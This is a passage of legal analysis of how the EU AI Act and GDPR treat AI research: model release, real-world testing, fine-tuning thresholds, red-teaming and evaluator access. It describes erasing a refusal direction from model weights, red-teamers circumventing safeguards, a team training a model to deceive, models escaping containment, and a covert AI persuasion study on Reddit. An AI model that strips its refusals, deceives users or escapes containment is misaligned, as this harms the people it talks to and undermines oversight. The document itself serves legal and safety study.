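Legal scholars have asked for official guidance for some time. According to the University of Tübingen's summary, Michèle Finck, who holds a chair in law and artificial intelligence, argues in her 2025 editorial *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, and may not give researchers the safe space legislators intended. She calls for clearer interpretation. Bizzaro and Napolitano go further and ask for detailed guidelines, standard models and predictable safe harbours. They warn against expecting too much from the GDPR's example, since they consider its research rules "more formalistic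 than effective".

Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain how a model differs from a system, when academic publication triggers duties, whether a licence can limit a model to research, and how far the exclusions apply to prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI. They would accept either an authoritative interpretation or a revision of the Act.

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission acknowledged that stakeholders had asked how to apply the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). It promised to make this "a priority" but set no date. The exclusions were not among the eleven sets of guidelines it listed for 2026, which cover subjects such as high-risk classification, transparency and the reporting of serious incidents. Interoperable Europe, a portal run by the Commission, repeated on 30 January 2026 that stakeholders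 had asked for clarification of the exclusions.

The Commission has begun issuing guidelines on some of the listed subjects. It published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May (Cuatrecasas, *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Guidelines on transparency followed in July, shortly before those duties began to apply (SCL, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026). No dedicated guidelines on the research exclusions appear to have been published by early December 2026.

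When the guidelines appear, they may not answer the questions that matter most to AI researchers. The Commission singled out pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. Wernick and Meding observe that, in the AI Omnibus proposal, the Commission recognised the need for guidance mainly because of medical AI. A hospital may therefore learn when it can try out diagnostic software before anyone explains whether a fine-tuned language model can meet the sole-purpose test. The guidelines would also not bind the Court of Justice.

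Wernick and Meding think that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement. They are more worried about university legal departments, which may tell researchers not to publish a model because nobody can say for certain that the Act allows it.

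## When publication or real-world testing ends the exclusion

Legal departments have an argument for advising against publishing a model. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that researchers develop and put into service solely for science, but it doesn't mention placing them on the market. Article 2(8) stops applying once someone places them on the market. If uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, a team that releases its model with a paper could lose both exclusions. Testing a system on real patients or job applicants can also end the Article 2(8) exclusion, even if nobody outside the project receives a copy.

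### From an upload to legal duties

Suppose the deception team has finished its experiments and wants to share its code and weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers exchange models. Wernick and Meding argue that this could trigger the Act's duties. Placing on the market requires a supply in the course of a commercial activity, but a free download can qualify. Offering a model for use over the cloud can also count. If the team adds an online demo, it supplies a system as well as a model.

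The team's duties would then depend on what it had released. Most research code falls into none of the regulated categories and creates no duties. Releasing a general-purpose model or a high-risk system could give the team the same duties as a company. Even if no authority took an interest, the team's peers might hold it to account, because the research ethics rules of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, require compliance with the AI Act.

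Researchers could reply that sharing models is part of research. NeurIPS, another leading conference, encourages authors to publish code and models, and other teams often need them to check a result. Wernick and Meding accept that this argument has some merit, but cite the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. Such investigation does not require uploading anything. A dictionary is weak authority for a term of EU law. The stronger objection is that Article 2(8) covers "any research" only until the system or model reaches the market, so calling the release research does not extend the exclusion.

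Wernick and Meding overstate the conflict when they conclude that conferences require authors to publish their models, since they earlier describe this as only encouraged. A team can publish its paper without releasing the model's weights. The Act therefore threatens others' ability to reproduce findings more than a team's ability to publish them.

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reads Article 2(6) more broadly. It treats a system as exempt if its developers made it solely for research and either put it into service or placed it on the market for that purpose alone. The text gives this reading some support, because Article 2(6) excludes systems and models rather than particular acts. But the legislators mentioned both placing on the market and putting into service in Article 2(8), and only putting into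 service in Article 2(6), which looks deliberate. A team that uploads a model publicly also cannot ensure that everyone uses it for science. Researchers would be safer to plan on the narrower reading.

Companies face an additional risk. Suppose a firm publishes an early version of its CV-ranking system with a conference paper, two years before it plans to sell the product. Wernick and Meding warn that the release could bring the whole development project under the Act prematurely, even if the firm intended to comply at launch.

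Until December 2027, however, an early release could also help the firm. Under the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council confirmed that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new requirements apply can remain there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. If a conference release counts as placing on the market, the system might qualify for this grace period. Few firms would benefit, because an early research version will rarely reach launch unchanged.

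### Is an academic release a "commercial activity"?

Academics' most promising defence is that they do not supply their models commercially. The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains the EU's product rules, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities decide case by case whether a supply is commercial, considering how regular the supplies are, the characteristics of the product and the producer, and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count.

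The deception team has a good case on these criteria, because it is releasing one model, free of charge, so that other scientists can check its results. But Wernick and Meding think "commercial" should cover professional activity in general. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that public bodies can be providers, and that many high-risk uses occur in public administration, so the Act would lose much of its purpose if it excluded non-commercial bodies. They add that the Act's exception for personal, non-professional activity covers deployers but not providers.

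Putting a system into service requires no commercial activity, which weakens the argument about public bodies. A tax authority that builds and uses its own fraud-detection software becomes a provider even if it never supplies the software to anyone. A narrow reading of "commercial" would therefore leave most public uses of AI within the Act, and would mainly exempt people who share a system without using it on the public themselves. The exception for personal use does not settle the matter either, because it covers only the use of systems, not their supply.

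A university's case is weaker if it releases models regularly, has a corporate sponsor that wants to use them, or plans a spin-off company. Wernick and Meding cite Finck's warning that commercial activity is hard to assess in collaborations between different kinds of partners. Most of the criteria count against a company, because it supplies models in a business context, often repeatedly, and a free release may attract customers to its paid products.

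Another defence relies on the freedom of science in Article 13 of the Charter. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act already protects this freedom through its exclusions, which fail to account for publication. They are probably right if a researcher asks a court to create a new exclusion. But courts interpret ambiguous terms in EU legislation in light of the Charter, so a university could use it to support a narrow reading of "commercial activity". Company scientists can invoke the same freedom, but a court would probably find it easier to justify restrictions on a business.

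Finally, researchers can argue that the Act regulates finished products, which come from industry, not science. Bizzaro and Napolitano give this some support, writing that research institutions must ensure compliance when they release a model "as a finished product". Wernick and Meding reply that the Act covers people's rights as well as product safety, and that it may be impossible to tell when an AI system is finished, because systems can keep adapting after deployment. The argument works reasonably well for a script that reproduces one experiment. It fails for general-purpose models, which the Act regulates even though other companies still have to build products from them.

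A university should therefore argue mainly that it is not engaged in commercial activity, and use the Charter in support. For a company, the argument about finished products is the best of the three, but only if the released model is an experiment very different from anything it sells. It will usually protect itself better by choosing carefully what to release.

### How far open-source licences help

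Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. This exclusion is narrower than researchers often assume, and it makes little difference to developers because the systems it covers would have almost no duties anyway.

Providers of general-purpose models gain more from an open-source licence, which can free them from the duties to document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a provider qualifies only if it does not monetise the model and makes its parameters, architecture and usage information public. These conditions come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the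 scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the rules.

Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this relief. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, even if the models are open-source.

The table assumes the worst case for researchers, in which a release counts as placing on the market and they are the provider.

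| What the team releases | Main duties | What an open-source licence changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a small model that identifies plants | None | Nothing |
| An online demo that ranks CVs for recruiters | High-risk requirements from December 2027 | Nothing |
| A chatbot demo | Transparency towards users | Nothing |
| A general-purpose model without systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Removes the documentation duties |
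| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, plus risk assessment, incident reports and security | Nothing |

A model is not open-source just because it is free to download. Wernick and Meding point out that not all models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, have an open-source licence, and that computer scientists find correct licensing there difficult.

The form of the release can matter more than the licence. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers publish only the weights, because the high-risk requirements apply to systems. The European Commission confirms in its answers to stakeholders that a model alone is not a system. A team that studies bias in recruitment could therefore share its CV-ranking model without the demo. This approach does not work for general-purpose models, which have their own duties.

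### Research-only licences and disclaimers

A licence that permits only research can also help show that a system is not high-risk. Under the Act, that classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets. If the recruitment team states that others may use its system to study bias but not to select applicants, the team has a good argument that the system is not high-risk. The statement is also evidence that the team did not intend to supply the system commercially.

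If a recruiter ignores the statement and uses the system to select applicants, the recruiter can become the provider in the team's place. The team would normally have to help the recruiter by supplying documentation and technical access. Under Article 25(2), which the AI Omnibus rewrote, the team avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the accompanying documentation can be enough.

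But providers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Wernick and Meding propose letting researchers label their releases "pre-compliance research publications", though they accept that the label would not protect a system with obvious risks to health, safety or rights. They also consider the strength of disclaimers and licences uncertain.

A disclaimer may do little to avoid the ninth prohibition. The prohibition covers releasing an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can, without significant technical modification, foreseeably and reproducibly produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, alongside measures such as data cleaning and refusal training. But a licence that only forbids such images would probably not be enough, because the rule requires safeguards that reliably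 prevent them.

A licence that confines a general-purpose model to research is not open-source, so the provider loses the relief from documentation duties. According to Wernick and Meding, however, the Commission's guidelines allow open-source licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. If a research-only restriction does not qualify on that ground, a university that has trained its own general-purpose model must choose between a licence that supports its scientific purpose and one that reduces its paperwork. The choice is easier for a small specialised model, because there is hardly any open-source relief to lose.

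### Testing outside the laboratory

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a team can lose the exclusion even if it never releases its system. A mistake in the laboratory usually affects only a benchmark score, but if a recruiter tries the same software on actual applicants, a mistake can prevent someone from getting a job.

The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the tester meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. If the tester breaks those conditions, the trial may count as putting the system into service.

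Article 57 concerns regulatory sandboxes, and Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems outside them. The main conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* are as follows:

- The provider writes a testing plan, which the national market surveillance authority must approve. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, but only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the provider has to wait for an authorisation.
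- The provider registers the test and has an establishment or legal representative in the EU.
- Participants give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the deletion of their personal data.
- The test lasts no longer than six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
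- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.

The provider must also report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the ordinary rules. Authorities can inspect without warning. As under Article 89, the tester gets relief in return for safeguards, but these conditions are stricter on consent. The GDPR often allows research without consent and lets a controller refuse an erasure request that would defeat the research. Article 60 has no such exception when a participant withdraws.

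It is less clear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60 at present, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A team that tests recruitment software in early 2027 would still be wise to follow the procedure, since it may later want to use the results as evidence of compliance. If a system is not high-risk, Article 60 provides no procedure, and the tester has only the duties the Act normally attaches to such a system.

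In a sandbox, the provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system under supervision for a limited time, which can include real-world tests. Data protection authorities take part if the system processes personal data, which makes a sandbox attractive for projects that raise questions under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, may also set up a sandbox at EU level, but must give priority to small and mid-sized companies. The amended text does not mention universities in that priority rule.

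Both routes suit developers who want to bring a product to market, but they fit purely scientific field experiments poorly, and the Act may not regulate those experiments at all. The sentence about real-world testing limits only Article 2(8), and the definition of such testing concerns tests that check compliance with the Act. If the deception team's chatbot met the sole-purpose test, the team could arguably try it on members of the public without obtaining their consent under the AI Act, while a company testing CV-sorting software would need consent from every applicant. The GDPR and national ethics rules may fill this gap, but how they do so varies between member states.

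### Two ways to test software in a hospital

It can be hard to tell when medical software has moved from development to real-world testing. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a system in a hospital room that records conversations and diagnoses and sends them to a laboratory, where the developers test its predictions. Doctors and patients never see the output. The authors conclude that this "silent mode" may still be real-world testing if the system is meant to support diagnosis, because the developers are testing it for that purpose. If the system is there only to check the hardware, the data transfer or the effect of background noise, it may remain in the development phase.

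A reasonable counterargument is that a silent system cannot change anyone's treatment, so the main risk is to privacy, which the GDPR already covers. A small change in procedure could also change the legal result. If the hospital instead collected the recordings as a data set and the developers analysed them in the laboratory a month later, Article 2(8) would probably apply. A team that does not need a live connection could avoid the question this way, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

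In the other example, a hospital uses an AI system for six months with patients' consent and the authorities' approval. When the analysis appeared in January 2026, Article 60, on real-world testing, did not yet cover most medical devices. In July, the AI Omnibus extended it to those devices and to other products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. The rules on testing medical devices still apply, so approval under the AI Act alone will not be enough.

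A project's purpose can also change. In one scenario, developers start building a melanoma detector for patients, then decide halfway through to use it only for research, and do so. Meszaros and colleagues consider it unclear whether the sole-purpose test must be met throughout the project. They also ask whether a research model that later proves commercially valuable loses its exclusion retroactively. The more natural reading is that the Act applies from the new use onwards, since it would be harsh to punish a team for experiments that were lawful when it carried them out.

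The analysis also includes hypothetical ways of avoiding the rules, such as a Belgian company having its model tested on patients in India. Its authors expect such schemes to fail because the AI Act covers systems that affect people in the EU. That does not protect the Indian patients, since the company might well finish the test before the Act applied to it. The GDPR, by contrast, covers processing by a company established in the EU wherever the patients live. All these cases are thought experiments, which can reveal gaps in the wording but not how often anyone uses them.

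### Publication under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, publishing results helps a controller show that its project is research, since transparency is one of the EDPB's six factors. The research rules also continue to apply after publication. If the deception team keeps chat logs so that others can verify its paper, it can still rely on the longer storage period, but it must continue to pseudonymise the data, control access and review whether it still needs the logs. The AI Act has no comparable stage between full exclusion and full application.

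The two laws therefore create conflicting incentives for researchers, but only over releasing code and models. Publishing a paper can satisfy the EDPB's transparency factor without placing anything on the market. Researchers would face more pressure to release their models if the Council's definition of scientific research became law. It would require verifiable and transparent results, and in machine learning other teams may need the model's weights to verify a result.

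The GDPR does not encourage every release, either. If the team trained its model on real conversations, the weights may reproduce parts of them, and nobody can recall every copy after a public upload. The team could instead supply the weights to named laboratories that agree to use them only for research. This would keep the team closer to the exclusion in Article 2(6), and it could ask the laboratories to delete their copies if someone found a user's conversation in the model's output.

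## Safety research by universities and independent evaluators

A laboratory that receives the deception team's weights may want to study the model's internals, train it further or test it on volunteers. Universities and independent evaluators do all of these things, and they also test commercial models that they can access only as customers. Each kind of project raises the questions of whether the AI Act imposes duties on the researchers, whether the present exclusions remove those duties, and whether a GDPR-style exemption would change the result. Such an exemption would define scientific research much as the EDPB does in its six-factor test, and would relieve researchers of particular duties if they adopted safeguards.

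### Interpretability work on open weights

Suppose three doctoral students want to know how a language model represents the difference between true and false statements. They download an open-weight model, run thousands of sentences through it, record its internal activity and train a small classifier on the recordings. They publish a paper and the classifier, but no new language model.

The Act imposes almost no duties on universities and independent evaluators that study a model someone else developed. If they add an interface, they may become the provider of an AI system, but that system would be in the lowest risk category. When it prepared the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into that category and have no requirements to meet. Researchers could still have one general duty. Article 4, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces,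 requires all providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. AI researchers should be able to meet this requirement easily.

The students therefore have few obligations for the exclusions to remove or a derogation to relax. They would be worse off only if legislators imposed the conditions on research itself. They might then need a research plan and an ethics opinion to inspect numbers on a university computer, with hardly any added protection for the public.

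If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, the European Commission (2025) treats anyone who builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU as the model's provider. A student who adds a chat window to such a model could, on paper, take on the same duties as the company that trained it. The research exclusions would matter a great deal in that situation.

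### Fine-tuning a large open model and releasing the result

A team that trains an open model further and publishes the new weights has to know whether it has become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not define when it does. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

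Suppose the original took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations and the fine-tune takes 10<sup>21</sup>. The share is

10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) = 0.00002, or 0.002 per cent.

The threshold, one third of the original training compute, would be about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly 17,000 times what the team used. A single data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would complete the team's fine-tune in about a month, but would take some 1,300 years to reach the threshold.

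Developers do not always disclose how much computation they used. A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the figure may use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The example is well below both thresholds.

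A university is more likely to cross the threshold with a small model. If the original model took 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, a team that continued its training on a large collection of Irish texts would pass the one-third threshold at 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. With 64 of the same chips, that takes less than three weeks. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification requires more computation on a larger model. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present.

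A team that passes the threshold only has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The team would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. When several universities commission a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, so a university that coordinates would usually take on the provider's obligations.

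The European Commission still used this criterion in its online answers in April 2026, but presented one third as the dividing line, whereas the guidelines call it only indicative. The difference matters for safety research because a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, warns that the threshold may miss changes that use little computation but alter a model's behaviour and risks.

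The interpretability paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the model's internal activity that governed whether it refused a harmful request. Erasing that direction from the weights largely stopped the refusals, without any fine-tuning. Someone who did this to a very capable model and published the result would fall far below the one-third compute threshold but could still have changed the systemic risk significantly.

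The deception team has a better case if its fine-tune teaches the model to lie in a few narrow settings without changing its refusals. It would be sensible to record the computation used, test the model for dangerous capabilities before and after, and write down why the difference is not significant. If the team had instead used a company's online fine-tuning service, the company might count as the modifier, because the Commission takes into account who controls the weights.

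The exclusions cover training but may end when the model is released. For most university fine-tunes, it is therefore the compute criterion that keeps the team from counting as a provider. A GDPR-style exemption would matter only for the rare team that does count as one. Such a team could keep some relief after release if, for example, it supplied the weights only to named laboratories. Wernick and Meding suggest a more modest measure, giving researchers who must comply the same privileges as small companies. Neither measure would apply to someone who removes a model's refusals using little compute, unless the authorities first decide that this person is a provider.

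### Red-teaming a commercial model through its interface

An evaluator who tests a commercial chatbot for dangerous answers is at most a deployer under the AI Act and normally has few duties. A psychologist who uses a chatbot to sort interview transcripts is in much the same position.

Researchers need to take more care with the prohibitions. The newest one forbids a deployer to use a system for the purpose of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus expressly includes deployers who circumvent a system's safeguards for that purpose, and circumventing safeguards is part of red-teaming. The defence for testers covers only child sexual abuse material. An evaluator of intimate-image safeguards could argue that the purpose was to measure the safeguards, but would be legally safer using pictures of adults who had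 given explicit consent, or of people who do not exist.

Neither research exclusion helps here, just as neither helps a university that buys an emotion-recognition product to measure its errors. A GDPR-style exemption would help slightly, because legislators could extend the testers' defence to the other prohibitions on condition that testers store the test outputs securely and delete them promptly. It would change nothing for most red-teaming, because the evaluator has no duties under the Act to be exempted from.

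The GDPR itself may apply to safety testing. If a tester gets a model to reproduce someone's address from its training data, the tester holds personal data and needs a legal ground for keeping it. The GDPR's research rules may excuse the tester from tracing and informing everyone whose details appear, but they do not permit publishing the address as proof.

### An experiment on AI persuasion

Suppose a university recruits 2,000 adults to discuss a coming referendum online. Half of them talk to a person and half to a chatbot that the researchers built from an open-weight model and instructed to change people's minds. Participants don't learn which they talked to until the end, because people may react differently to arguments they know come from a machine.

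Article 50 requires the provider of a system that talks to people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The researchers in this project want to conceal that fact. Article 5 prohibits manipulation only if several conditions are all met. In Osborne Clarke's text, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Honest arguments about a referendum, followed by a full explanation, would hardly meet all of these conditions, but an experiment in which a chatbot used invented evidence to talk patients out of their medication might well meet them.

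If the researchers built the chatbot only for the study, Article 2(6) probably removes both sets of duties, though this is less certain if the chatbot contains someone else's general-purpose model. If the exemption applies, the participants have no right under the Act to know that they are talking to a machine.

In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum without telling anyone there. Some of the accounts used invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, and the researchers used another model to guess users' age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After protests, the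 researchers decided not to publish their results.

A team in the EU that repeated the study today with a purpose-built system could argue that the AI Act did not apply. The GDPR would still apply, and the guesses about people's political views would count as sensitive data.

A GDPR-style exemption would make the greatest difference here. If the AI Act borrowed Article 89's threshold of serious impairment, the referendum researchers could delay telling participants about the chatbot, because telling them earlier would spoil the comparison. In return, the Act could require them to obtain approval from an ethics committee, explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data. The Zurich study suggests that the committee's conditions would have to be binding. The study would also be harder to justify under such a rule, since nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in an experiment.

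### Three difficult evaluators

If a derogation used something like the six factors, some independent evaluators could find them harder to satisfy than a university would, because safety evaluation has its own practices on secrecy, money and qualifications.

The first case is an evaluator who finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model and does not publish it. Under the third factor, others should be able to check the results, but the EDPB accepts sharing with "other parties", of which publication is only one example. If trade secrets can justify limits on access, public safety seems at least as good a reason. The evaluator could publish the method and the overall success rate, and give the exact prompts only to the developer, a government institute and one or two other qualified teams. An evaluator who showed the findings to nobody would have a weak claim, even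 with a good motive.

A contract with a developer can restrict the researchers' freedom to publish, which the fourth factor protects. An evaluator may choose to withhold a finding, but it lacks that freedom if its client forbids publication. Payment alone should do little harm, but much depends on who chooses the tests and who may edit the report. As with the sleep-app company, the developer may delay publication for a fixed period, for example while it repairs a flaw, but may not veto the conclusions. If the developer also decides why and how the evaluator handles personal data, the evaluator may be only its processor, a body that acts on a controller's instructions. The developer would then have to show that the work is research.

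For evaluators without a doctorate, good evidence of experience would include earlier evaluations that other researchers have used, or flaws they found that developers have confirmed and fixed. The EDPB also wants researchers to be open about the assumptions and values that may influence their work, and about the remaining uncertainty. That seems fair to ask of both an organisation that raises money on its belief that AI could cause a catastrophe and a consultancy that hopes for another contract from the developer.

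### What an exemption cannot supply

No research exemption obliges a company to cooperate with researchers. An evaluator with an ordinary account sees only the answers that pass the company's filters. To find out what the model can do without those filters, or why it gave an answer, the evaluator may need the company to provide a version with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning or its weights. Article 89 of the GDPR does not oblige companies to share data with researchers either. In the example of the 100,000 conversations, the university obtained the data because the company agreed to supply them.

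The company can also stop the research. Terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, so good red-teaming can look like misuse. The company may then close the account or threaten to sue for breach of contract. The artist Reid Southen lost access to Midjourney, an image generator, while testing whether it reproduced frames from films.

Criminal law is a smaller risk for an evaluator who only writes prompts. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right where someone breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A recital adds that a breach of terms of service alone should not create criminal liability. The risk grows if a test gives the evaluator access to other customers' data, or if an AI agent under test escapes its test environment and enters someone else's computer.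 An exemption from the AI Act would not be a defence to a charge of unlawful access.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting trusted outside bodies such as universities approve researchers or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

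The objection that companies could no longer tell researchers from criminals has some force, because a malicious user can claim to be doing research and the company sees only the prompts. The proposal partly answers this objection. A company could still sue anyone who broke the disclosure rules, and outside approval would mean it did not have to judge every applicant itself. But approval takes time and favours people with institutional connections over self-taught evaluators.

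In October 2024 the United States refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from its ban on circumventing technical protections. The Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account controls rather than from the ban. In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, called for standard flaw reports and a centre to pass them on to every company affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a model safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Both the paper's proposals and the safe harbour still depend on the companies' consent.

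### The Code of Practice

The EU's nearest thing to a safe harbour is in the general-purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, deals with outside evaluators in two places.

Before release, signatories to the Code must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They may also go ahead without external evaluators if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified, but they must then account for the added uncertainty when they assess the risk. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience, and adequate information security, but the Code does not require a degree.

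After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. This access must also cover that version's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

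They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must in turn keep to five conditions:

- not to disrupt the service deliberately;
- not to seek out users' confidential data unlawfully, and to delete any that they come across;
- not to use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
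- not to use their findings as a threat;
- to follow the company's published disclosure procedure, under which it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

This promise is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for and, like Article 89, it gives researchers something valuable in return for safeguards. Its weakness is that it appears to protect only evaluators the company has selected, so an outside researcher with an ordinary account can hardly rely on it. Because the Code asks for an "adequate" number of evaluators, the company largely decides how many there are. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. If a signatory cut off an evaluator's access, the evaluator could complain to the AI Office but would probably have no claim of their own in court.

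### Evaluations by the AI Office

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents the Office has requested are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

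Detailed rules on the technical means of access and the selection of experts have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft, the Commission could require access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, far more than most outside evaluators see.

One source of experts is the Act's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's rules, its members should be independent of every AI provider. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. Its members took up their posts in June 2026. By late November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents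 in which models had escaped containment. The notice mentions the Office's first enforcement actions but no evaluation under Article 92.

Article 92 of the AI Act helps universities only indirectly. It gives the Commission the power to evaluate models, and the Commission decides what to test and which experts to appoint to work on its behalf. A researcher with worrying results can report them to the scientific panel but cannot require it to act. Appointed experts may see far more of a model than independent red-teamers, who have little access, but they may be unable to publish their findings as freely as red-teamers can.

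### The Digital Services Act as a comparison

EU law gives researchers a right to access data from large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform is established. If the regulator approves the project and grants the status of "vetted researcher", the platform must hand over the data, even if they are not public. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

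The conditions are similar to the GDPR's safeguards, but stricter about the person. Vetted researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding;
- protect the data, and ask only for what the research needs;
- study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures against them;
- publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

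An evaluator who works alone or for a profit-making company would fail the first condition but might still satisfy the six factors. A separate rule on publicly accessible data does not require membership of a research organisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Most safety evaluators cannot use Article 40 at present, because it covers very large platforms and search engines, and most AI models are neither. Under Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, an AI system can itself qualify as a very large platform or search engine, or be embedded in one, so the most popular chatbots could be covered. Even then, Article 40 gives a right to data. A vetted researcher might obtain records of how a chatbot answered questions before an election, which would suit the persuasion team. But an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities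 needs to put new questions to the model, preferably to a version without its filters, and Article 40 was not written to provide that kind of access.

The table compares the four projects, with the help that each would need from outside any research exemption.

| Project | Duties under the AI Act | Effect of the present exclusions | Effect of a GDPR-style exemption | Other help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
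| Interpretability on open weights | Almost none | Little to remove, unless the developer has ruled out use in the EU | None, if conditions apply only to relief from duties | Developers who keep publishing weights |
| Fine-tuning and release | Usually none for general-purpose models below one third of the original compute, unless the change is significant | Cover the training, but may end with release | Could keep some relief in place after release for the few teams that become providers | Clear guidance on small changes with large effects |
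| Red-teaming through an interface | Few, apart from the prohibitions | None | Could extend the testers' defence to other prohibitions | Deeper access; protection from bans and lawsuits |
| Persuasion experiment | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; ban on harmful manipulation | Probably remove both if the system exists only for the study | Would permit temporary concealment, with binding ethics review and a later explanation | Platform data, if the study concerns a large online service |

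## Safety research inside frontier developers

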